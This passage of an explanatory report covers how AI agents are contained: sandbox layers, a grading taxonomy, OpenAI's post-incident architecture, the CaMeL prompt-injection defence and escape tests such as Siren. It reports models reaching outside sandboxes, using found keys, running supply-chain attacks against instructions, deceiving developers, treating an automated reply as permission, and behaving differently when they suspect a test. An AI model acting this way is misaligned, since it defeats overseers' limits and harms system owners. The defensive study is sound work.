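The proof is sound, but the paper's title overstates the result, as does the headline of the announcement from the Max Planck Society, one of the research organisations involved, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The paper calls a machine "containable" only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Disconnecting the machine from everything meets the first requirement but not the second. An operator can cut off a particular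 machine without solving the halting problem, because this doesn't require predicting what the machine would have done.

The proof even relies on isolation. Step 3 works only if running T is harmless in itself, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the proof, is isolated from the external world. Their result is therefore about how hard it is to let a machine act while blocking only its harmful actions.

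The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group in Cambridge, raised another objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is predictable. CSER adds that developers could in principle build an advanced AI that does not run arbitrary programs, but accepts that the consequences of a complex system may still be very hard to foresee.

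Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that the theorem rules out any procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. But they give a similar reply, that developers could build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned and require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. This would move the proof from the finished model to its design. It offers little immediate help with language models, which get their behaviour from training and have no such proofs.

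Alfonseca and colleagues narrowed their own claim before publication. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier draft (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), argued that containment as such was impossible, whereas the published version makes that argument about "total containment". They also accept in the published version that approximate methods can make progress on problems of this type. In the best case, the error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful would be arbitrarily small but never zero. This falls well short of claiming that control is hopeless, and people use imperfect checks on software every day.

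The result matters most for safeguards that have to predict harm. A classifier that reads an agent's program to predict what it will do cannot be right about every possible program, however it is trained. If it errs on the side of caution, it will also block harmless programs. An allowlist on network traffic avoids this problem because it checks each destination against a list, regardless of the program's purpose. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer limits that don't depend on prediction, not a reason to abandon limits.

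### What a proof of isolation covers

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, in which people prove mathematically that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and so cannot contain a superintelligence. This may well be true of proofs about the AI, but it need not be true of proofs about the software that surrounds it, which engineers can keep small and simple even when the AI is neither. Lampson had already observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself.

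The best-known example of such software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and which programs can communicate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took around 20 person-years.

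The proof rules out entire classes of programming error in the C code, including several that attackers commonly exploit. Later proofs extended it to the compiled machine code on some processors. Other proofs showed that, with suitable settings, the kernel stops one compartment from altering another's data or learning about it through the storage the kernel manages. These results apply to every program that could run inside a compartment, however intelligent or hostile, which testing could not establish.

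They also rest on assumptions, and the isolation can fail if one of them is false.

| Left outside the proof | How isolation could still fail |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor or another device does not behave as the proof assumes |
| Start-up code and some low-level code | An error takes effect before or beneath the verified C code |
| Configuration | An administrator grants a permission that the program should not have |
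| Timing | One program learns something from how long operations take |

Hardware sometimes violates the assumptions on which a proof depends. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that could let a program read memory it was not permitted to access. A proof about a kernel's code would not have revealed them, because the flaws were in the processors.

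Misconfiguration is a more ordinary risk. If an administrator gives the invoice agent access to the payroll folder, a verified kernel will allow that access. Lampson's problem also remains for timing, because the proofs about information flow cover the kernel's storage but not the covert timing channels that were so hard to close.

Most agents run on much larger systems. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has proved anything comparable about all of it. Engineers can run a whole Linux system inside a compartment of a small verified kernel, so that a flaw in Linux does not by itself open the outer boundary. But the agent will usually need some service outside the compartment, and the proof does not cover that service. In OpenAI's July incident, a verified kernel that allowed access to the flawed package service would have let the same requests through.

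## How limits are enforced outside the model, and what each layer costs

A working agent needs files, a network connection and usually a password or access key, and it can do harm through any of them. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent fixing a failing test, which needs the network to install packages, a key to call its model, and a way to hand back the changed code. The same access would let it leak data, misuse the key or change files that nobody has reviewed. Developers therefore run the agent on an isolated machine and limit each kind of access separately.

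### Compute isolation

Compute isolation separates the agent's programs from the host, the computer they run on. It stops them from reading the host's memory, other customers' data or files that nobody has shared with them. The main types differ in how much of the host's software the agent can reach.

In a container, the agent has its own view of files, programs and networks, but its programs still send their requests to the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could give the agent access to the host and every other container on it. gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of these requests, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

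A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get through the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the machine's simulated devices. Firecracker, a widely used monitor, simulates only a few devices, which leaves less software to attack. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Amazon and companies that host sandboxes for agents, such as E2B and Vercel, run customers' code in Firecracker micro-VMs.

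| Type | What separates the agent from the host | What must work correctly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Separate views of files, programs and networks | The host's kernel and the container's settings | Start-up work that can outweigh a very short task |
| gVisor | A second kernel that handles most requests | gVisor and the host functions it still uses | Slower file access, and trouble with some programs |
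| Micro-VM | Its own kernel and the processor's virtualisation features | The monitor, the host's virtualisation code and the processor | A machine to start for every job |

Some products are easier to rank by strength than others. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata, which puts each container in a small virtual machine, because the host still handles some of gVisor's requests. *SideKernel* notes that a micro-VM is harder to compare with Seatbelt, the macOS feature that Claude Code uses, because programs under Seatbelt share the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces a detailed policy on them.

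Whether the overhead matters depends on the task. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. This hardly affected the agents, which waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from the model. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a Python program that runs for only 50 milliseconds, where setting up a container or micro-VM can take a disproportionate amount of work. It also says that gVisor causes difficulties for build tools that depend on fine details of the kernel.

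Isolation can also make a product less reliable. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the user and the model out of the virtual machine, but code that the agent executes still runs inside it. The company says this had little effect on security, because the machine still limits what that code can reach.

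A virtual machine normally depends on a trustworthy host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by using confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. One machine holds the agent, and a second holds the software that checks the agent's requests. An agent that takes over its own machine still cannot change the rules or read the passwords in the second.

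They explicitly define the trusted computing base as the hardware, its firmware and everything in the second machine, including a kernel, the rule-checking software and the programs that serve files and network connections. In the prototype, which ran on a development board, file performance and the delay for small messages each worsened by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by 51–70%. The lower throughput would slow an agent that moves large datasets but have little effect on one that mostly waits for a model.

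### Files, network and credentials

A file boundary determines what the agent can read, change and delete. The host enforces it by giving the sandbox access only to certain folders. Cowork offers three settings for each folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The trusted computing base includes the software that shares the folder, and the boundary also depends on the user choosing the right folder.

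Tracekit Box, an early open-source sandbox from Ghosh's company, gives the agent a copy of the project with the stored keys removed. The agent's changes come back as a list of edits, and software on the host applies rules to each file before it writes anything to the real project. This protects the original, but somebody has to write those rules and give explicit consent for sensitive files.

A tighter file boundary leaves the agent with less to work on. When Claude runs code for users of its chat website, each session gets a temporary file system on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says little can go wrong there, but the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files.

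Network rules limit which systems the agent can contact and send data to. The weakest kind is a setting that directs programs to send their traffic through a filter, because it works only for programs that follow the setting. A firewall on the host does not depend on programs following a setting.

Tracekit Box goes further and gives the virtual machine no network card. The agent can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections on the agent's behalf. This removes kinds of traffic that a filter might overlook. Ghosh mentions a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent contacted an outside chatbot by a path its network filter did not cover.

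Even when there is no network card, the boundary depends on the proxy, the allowlist and the services on that list. Ghosh says the system decides which hosts an agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them. Ghosh adds that a permitted service could pass data on if it fetches material for its callers. After a failure in Cowork, Anthropic began to treat each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address.

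An allowlist also interrupts work when the agent needs an address nobody anticipated. In Tracekit Box, such a request normally waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. An agent running overnight will probably get no answer.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are safest outside the sandbox. In Tracekit Box, the agent holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to the service the key belongs to. If the agent sends the placeholder elsewhere, the recipient gets nothing useful.

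This prevents theft but not misuse. The invoice agent could still enter a false payment, because the proxy would add the accounting password to that request as it does to any other. Cowork reduces the harm by giving the virtual machine a single-session token that has limited permissions and can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. The main drawback is the work of setting up and maintaining these arrangements, since somebody has to specify which service each key belongs to. The proxy also has to read traffic that would otherwise stay encrypted, so it becomes a more sensitive part of the trusted computing base.

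### Approval and logging

The layers described so far control what an agent can reach, and approval controls which actions it can take with that access, such as paying a supplier or deleting a record. A person can approve each action, or a program called a policy engine can apply written rules.

A policy engine works best when actions arrive in a fixed form. If every payment request has a field for the supplier's account, a rule can refuse any change to that field, however the agent explains it. A list of forbidden commands is much weaker, because the agent can often get the same result with a different command.

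Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary rather than relying on human approval for technical commands, because Cowork's typical user is an office worker who cannot be expected to read them. Tracekit Box keeps human approval but limits the demands on the approver by allowing at most 16 requests to wait at once.

Logging does not block anything, but it can reveal that another layer has failed, as long as the agent cannot alter the log. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, the second virtual machine writes the log, and an outside ledger can hold evidence of earlier entries. If the agent later takes over the second machine too, investigators can still use that evidence to detect changes to those entries.

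Tracekit Box stops the sandbox if it cannot save a required record. This makes the record more complete, but a fault in the logging system then interrupts the agent's work. The record covers what crosses the sandbox boundary, but not every program the agent starts inside. Ghosh points out that a valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the record, not that the job was harmless.

Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

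### The agent sandbox taxonomy

"Sandboxed" could describe almost any combination of these layers. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published by the developer georgebuilds in March 2026, proposes a common way to grade them. It covers the six layers above and adds a seventh, resource limits, which stop an agent from using up the host's memory, disk or processor time. Georgebuilds had scored 26 products by the time of the announcement.

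Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, a separate score from 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust it, and labels for the systems it runs on. Network rules are the clearest example of the strength scale.

| Strength | Meaning | Example for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing restricts the agent | An open connection |
| 1: cooperative | The contained program can ignore the restriction | A setting that asks programs to use a filter |
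| 2: software-enforced | A separate program applies it, and an operator can change it | A proxy that receives all traffic |
| 3: kernel-enforced | The kernel applies it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A network filter in the kernel |
| 4: structural | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

A layer that scores 1 depends on the contained program's compliance, as a stated limit does. The full guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, also caps a layer at 1 if it has an override that lets the agent out. It gives human approval no strength score because the person, not the sandbox, provides the control.

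To apply the scale to the invoice agent, suppose the accounts department starts with a strong virtual machine and pays little attention to the other layers, then improves the weak ones.

| Layer | First set-up | Strength | Improved set-up | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Micro-VM | 4 | Unchanged | 4 |
| Resources | Fixed memory, disk and processor share | 4 | Unchanged | 4 |
| Files | A fresh system each session, plus the invoice folder | 4 | Unchanged | 4 |
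| Network | A filter that programs can ignore | 1 | A kernel-level allowlist outside the machine | 3 |
| Credentials | Accounting password readable in the sandbox | 0 | A proxy outside adds the password | 4 |
| Actions | A clerk approves payments | Not scored | A policy engine also refuses changes to bank details | 2 |
| Logs | Start and stop times | 1 | Every command and tool call | 2 |

Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The first set-up reaches that score only for files, so it is rated "partial". Even if the virtual machine has no flaws, an injected instruction could make the agent send the accounting password to a stranger. According to the guide, the most common configuration in practice combines strong isolation with an open network and readable credentials, which gives a false sense of security.

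The improved set-up addresses all seven threats in the taxonomy, but that doesn't make it safe. The scores reflect the kind of control and don't account for flaws in its software. The accounting system is still a permitted destination, and the policy engine enforces only the rules it has been given.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, tried to grade the environment in OpenAI's July incident. It gave the network boundary about a 2 but could not grade several other layers because OpenAI had not yet published enough about them. It also noted that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an emergency stop, and that its logging score doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person.

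The published scores need some caution too, because TechRadar says that nearly all of them come from documentation, not hands-on tests. Claude Code, for example, gets 3 for compute isolation, but its users can approve a command to run outside the sandbox. Under the rule on overrides, that would arguably reduce the score to 1 wherever users can give this approval. The project supplies a test program that runs inside a sandbox and checks what the sandbox blocks, which is better evidence than documentation.

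### Why layers must be independent

Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent must defeat two layers to escape, and each fails in 1% of serious attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of attempts.

Now add a shared cause that defeats both layers in 0.5% of attempts:

chance that both fail = 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0051

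The escape rate is then about 0.51%, 51 times the original figure. In 100,000 attempts, the developer should expect about 510 escapes instead of 10. Halving each layer's own failure rate would only reduce the total to about 0.50%, whereas removing the shared cause would bring it back to 0.01%.

The numbers are illustrative, but shared causes of failure are common. The original design of Cowork had six main isolation mechanisms. Counting them as six independent layers would exaggerate the protection, because the virtual machine's own kernel enforced four of them, and an agent with full control of that kernel could have removed all four. Anthropic designed the other two to survive this by enforcing them from outside the virtual machine.

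The taxonomy partly accounts for this problem, because a layer that depends on the compute boundary cannot score higher than that boundary. But when someone combines two products, the taxonomy takes the higher score at each layer, which can hide dependencies they share. For example, georgebuilds suggests combining Claude Code's sandbox with nono, another local tool. Both score 3 for compute isolation, but they rely on the same computer's kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both.

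A layer is more independent if it still helps after another has failed completely. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, an agent that reaches the network without passing through the second machine still has none of the user's credentials. It could send out the files it can read but could not log in to the user's accounts.

Independence also depends on how people configure the layers. If one administrator sets up two different firewalls from the same mistaken list of approved services, both will have the same error. OpenAI says that gaps also appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Controls that were independent when engineers built them may therefore not stay independent.

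### The architecture OpenAI announced in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a new architecture for its training and testing environments, after agents in the July incident reached the internet through a service their sandbox allowed. The earlier system ran each job in a container and controlled the network separately. The new one requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes.

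Network access is restricted separately by the sandbox and by the cluster, the group of computers on which many sandboxes run. An agent that escapes its virtual machine should therefore still face the cluster's limits. Outgoing traffic is allowed only to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system, but some can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other research jobs can get access to live pages case by case.

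OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still use. It is adding controls that prevent a job, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits or opening new routes out. Without these controls, an agent that gained administrator rights might rewrite the allowlist.

The company plans to use its own models to test all this continually for flaws in software, services and settings. But a testing model may share blind spots with the engineers or with the model the sandbox is meant to contain.

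Monitoring is another layer. Staff must normally pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a monitor's alert is false. OpenAI is also developing tools to stop whole groups of tests quickly. These tools address one of the gaps TechRadar found in the taxonomy, which does not score the response after a boundary fails.

The published overhead figure covers continuous monitoring but not the virtual machines or the network isolation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the jobs it watches. eWeek describes this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, but an extra 20% is one sixth of the total, and monitoring would take up that share of the cluster only if the company monitored everything running on it.

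Some containment measures delay work or make it less convenient. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. Researchers whose agents need live web pages must now get an exception, and each exception slightly widens the boundary.

OpenAI described many of these changes as still in progress, so the August plan is not evidence of how well the finished system works. In September, an agent found a path that the network filter did not cover, which suggests that the work was incomplete.

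### CaMeL: rules on where data may go

A sandbox can stop the invoice agent from reaching payroll, but the agent still has to read invoices and make payments, and an injected instruction could make it misuse that access. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), enforces rules on how information moves between these steps.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never sees untrusted material, while a quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate this with an agent that must find Bob's email address in a message channel and send him "Meeting at 3pm". The steps are:

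1. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send the text to that address.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the messages and passes them to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's rules.

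Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward company files. The privileged model never reads it, and the program contains no step that forwards files, so the instruction has no effect. If the stranger instead posts a false address for Bob, the program stays the same, but the quarantined model may return the wrong address. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would then block the agent's message to that address.

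The same rule would block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel. The developer could take addresses from a staff directory instead, or weaken the rule and accept some risk. CaMeL is also a poor fit for open-ended tasks. An agent that repairs software often has to read an error message before deciding what to do next, but a CaMeL program can only branch between steps that the privileged model planned in advance.

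On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an undated article from a security vendor, says that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL.

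CaMeL's protection may fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed through the database and coordinating agents as untrusted data, but reached the messaging agent as part of its own instructions. The messaging agent also emailed the details to an outside address.

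These tests used CaMeL without any rules on data, which might have blocked the email. They still show that CaMeL can fail to protect the plan when agents that are each secure alone communicate. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. An attacker who knows the design can still target the gap that ordinary CaMeL leaves between agents. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

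Another extension, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent starts. CaMeL applies its rules at each tool call, so a long task may fail near the end because it lacks a required approval. The extension translates the plan into a mathematical model of its possible steps and checks it against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If the plan fails this check, the privileged model can try to repair it. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

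CaMeL is mainly a defence against prompt injection, and it treats the user's request as trusted. If the privileged model misinterprets that request or produces a harmful plan of its own, only the rules on tool calls can block the resulting actions. Those rules don't govern what happens inside a tool, so an agent that can run any program it writes still needs a sandbox around that program.

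## Experiments on whether models stay inside when they could leave

The number of escapes a developer should expect depends on how strong the boundary is and how often the agent tries to cross it. Attempts are hard to measure in a sound sandbox, because an agent that finds no way out never has to decide whether to take one. Researchers therefore build sandboxes with deliberate flaws, or simulate a wider network, and record what the model does. A 2026 benchmark by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that at least some models could escape badly configured containers, but this ability doesn't show how often they would do so without permission.

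### How Siren works

O’Rahilly and Kaviani published Siren, Anthropic's test of this behaviour, on 24 November 2026. It has 26 sandboxes, each deliberately weakened with a misconfiguration or a publicly known flaw. The sandboxes use five common kinds of isolation, ranging from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Anthropic chose weaknesses that are easy to find, so that the results would depend on whether a model decided to use one and as little as possible on its skill.

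The model's task is routine system administration, according to Infobae. Something outside the sandbox would help the model finish it: an important file, an access key or a service that imitates the internet. Some tasks can't be finished from inside, so a model that respects the boundary has to stop and admit that it failed. The invoice agent would face a similar choice if one invoice were missing and a wrong setting let it open the finance director's mailbox, which might contain a copy.

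The scenarios also include text that makes leaving more tempting. It might stress a deadline, describe what is at stake or ask for a thorough search, but it never gives permission to leave. Anthropic used Claude to write and try out these texts, and AI judges removed any that were unrealistic or could count as permission. This produced more than 1,700 scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) adds that every model faces the same fixed scenarios.

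A model that leaves its sandbox enters a larger one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) explains that this outer sandbox is not connected to the real world, so an escape cannot cause a security problem outside it.

Six Claude models took the test without the safeguards in Anthropic's products: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic recorded three measures:

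- **Reached outside:** the model looked at something beyond the boundary or tried to access it.
- **Used what was there:** the model used the bait.
- **Misaligned use:** the model used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

Misaligned use can occur without malice. In a typical case described by Clubic, the model reads an access key outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, having concluded that its task allows this. O'Rahilly and Kaviani take such cases as a sign that the model prioritizes its task over security.

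### What the models did

The four most recent models (Mythos 5.2 and the three 5.5 models) reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, and their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%. The two earlier models had higher rates of misaligned use, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In 1,700 scenarios, these rates correspond to between 10 and 27 cases for each recent model, about 216 for Mythos 5.1 and about 439 for Mythos 5.

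Some journalists confused the measures. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 0.6–1.6% as the share of cases in which recent models tried to leave the sandbox. Attempts to look or reach outside were at least 13 times as common. An engineer who relied on the reported figure would badly underestimate how often a boundary has to hold.

For containment, reaching outside is the more important measure. If the file beyond the boundary is a payroll record, the harm may be done once the agent has read it, whatever it does next. Misaligned use is a better guide to the model's judgement, because a look outside can be innocent. A human administrator investigating a failed backup would probably look around the machine too. But the definition of misaligned use favours the model, because it excludes any action that a reasonable reading of the task allows. The share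 of scenarios in which a system's owner would have objected is therefore probably between the two figures.

The improvement does not seem limited to Siren's scenarios. Faisal reports a separate escape evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time. The rate was much lower for three of the recent models, at 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

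Anthropic has only a partial explanation for the fall. It had added training to discourage models from crossing limits, both in the examples they learn from and in some of the settings used for reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and reward. O'Rahilly told Wired, according to ETV Bharat, that this could be a main reason for the improvement. But Infobae reports that Anthropic does not think this training is enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Clubic adds that the model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning. If a developer doesn't know why a rate fell, it is hard to be confident that the next model will keep the improvement.

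Some of the wording in the tasks also had a large effect. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. The rate fell by 23–26 points in five of the six models when the tasks left out both statements that the model had wide powers over its machine and requests for a thorough search with an account of where it had looked. Since the recent models reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios overall, these statements and requests probably accounted for a large part of their behaviour.

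This matters to operators because the risky phrases are ones a conscientious manager might write. An accounts clerk told to "check everywhere before you tell me it's missing" knows that "everywhere" excludes the finance director's mailbox, but an agent may take the instruction more literally. Pressure mattered much less, though people might expect it to be the main danger.

### Rules, a way to report flaws, and a classifier

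Anthropic then tested three remedies that leave the flaw in the sandbox and try to stop the model from using it. The simplest is to describe the sandbox in the system prompt and add six rules. The rules prohibit, among other things, reading the host machine's files, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to disallowed destinations. If the task needs access the model does not have, the model must stop and tell someone.

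With the description and six rules, models reached outside 68–96% less often, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of scenarios, compared with about 2% or less for the recent models. Since every model's rate fell by at least 68%, Mythos 5 must originally have reached outside in at least roughly 70% of scenarios.

The experiment cannot support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because every sandbox in it had a deliberate hole. To compare rules with walls, Anthropic would also have had to run the same models in properly configured sandboxes. The results do show that rules are worth having when a sandbox has a hole that nobody knows about.

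The next remedy gives the model a tool for reporting a flaw to the people who manage the sandbox. Without this tool, a model whose task requires outside access can only exploit the flaw or give up. Providing it lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7–33 percentage points. Anthropic also added a second tool that shows whether another model has already reported the flaw. With both tools, recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios.

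The reporting tool helps engineers strengthen the boundary, as well as improving the model's behaviour. Rules can keep an agent from using a hole in the boundary, but the hole remains for the next agent. If somebody reads the reports, an engineer can close it.

The third remedy is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks whether an action matches the user's request before the action runs. When Anthropic replayed the episodes of misaligned use, the classifier blocked the first command directed at the bait in 96–100% of cases. That is higher than the 83% of overeager actions that the company reports for the same kind of classifier elsewhere. However, Anthropic had tuned the classifier on these episodes, so it may do worse on new ones. The test also covered only shell commands, and the classifier does not check everything that Claude Code's tools can do.

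| Remedy | Scenarios in which models reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21–32% for the four recent models | 0.6–1.6% for recent models, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, 25.8% for Mythos 5 |
| Description and six rules | About 2% or less for recent models, nearly 25% for Mythos 5 | Not compared here |
| Tools to report flaws and see earlier reports | 1.1–10% for recent models | Not compared here |
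| Rules, tools and classifier together | 0–3.7% across the six models | 0% for five models, 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

The combination also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that they could have finished without leaving the sandbox. Clubic does not attribute the drop to any one of the remedies. Extra caution in the models and mistaken blocks by the classifier could each have caused it. A company would have to decide whether to accept a lower completion rate across all tasks in return for protection on the few where the sandbox has a hole.

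### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

Siren adds its remedies to a test separately, while OpenAI's preliminary result is for a product's system prompt and surrounding software together. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure it should not touch fell more than a hundredfold, or by over 99%, compared with a reduction of at most 96% for the rules in Siren. The tests measured different behaviour, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's arrangements are better, but both results suggest that the text and software around a model can change its behaviour a great deal.

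OpenAI did not publish the rate from which the fall begins. Without it, the figure is compatible with very different numbers of attempts.

| Rate without the product's software and prompt | Rate after a hundredfold fall | Expected attempts in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

In the top row, a company that spreads 100,000 runs over three months should expect several attempts a day, while in the bottom row it would probably see none. A company cannot work out which row applies to it from the ratio alone.

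The ratio may also be less certain than it sounds. Suppose a model compromises infrastructure in 10% of runs without the product's safeguards and 0.1% with them. A test of 1,000 runs with the safeguards would produce about one case. By chance, it could easily produce two, which would make the hundredfold reduction look fiftyfold, or none, which would make the safeguards look perfect. An outsider would need the number of runs as well as the baseline to judge the result.

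The result also doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the surrounding software. A company that builds its own agent on the same model will normally write its own prompt, so it may not get the same reduction. OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests didn't include the product's prompt, so the reduction would not have applied to them.

### Newer models are not always more restrained

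ETV Bharat suggests that smarter models may be less likely to give in to temptation, because models reason about the choice before acting. The Claude results fit this idea, but results from OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern.

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave it a security test to carry out in a simulation that could not affect any live system. AISI recorded whether the model attacked software outside the test's scope, looking in particular for supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people's programs depend on. AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block this activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

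The model sometimes deceived people, or at least simulated people. It invented identities to mislead software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. This goes further than the typical case in Siren, where a model uses a key it happens to find.

AISI also rewrote the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a target on the simulated internet. The usual weakness of a stated limit is that a model can still cross it, even when the wording is made clearer.

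GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is good, but it doesn't protect anyone if the agent can proceed on a vague answer. An enforced approval step would have blocked the action until someone with the authority to approve it did so.

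Unlike Siren's percentages, these count completed attacks, which require a model both to attempt the attack and to have the skill to finish it. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could therefore reflect capability as well as propensity. The models do differ in capability. In another AISI test, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the older models. This points to a change in propensity too, but its size cannot be determined from the figures for completed attacks.

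The risk to systems outside the sandbox depends on both how often a model tries to escape and how often it succeeds. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A model that tries half as often as its predecessor but is four times as likely to succeed on each attempt would escape twice as often.

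Models of a similar age can also differ in how well they follow rules. In 2025, researchers at Intuit, a financial software company, tested 13 openly available models with a framework called ASTRA (unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name). The models acted as agents and had to follow rules in their system prompts about tool use while under attack. They differed widely in how well they did so. The study did not test escape from a sandbox, but like Mythos 5's response to the six rules in Siren, it suggests that a prompt that restrains one model well may do little to restrain another.

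### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks somebody is testing it. In Siren, the four recent models raised the possibility of a test in their written reasoning in 43–67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 at the top of the range. The two earlier models did so in 29% and 36%. The models that behaved best also suspected a test most often.

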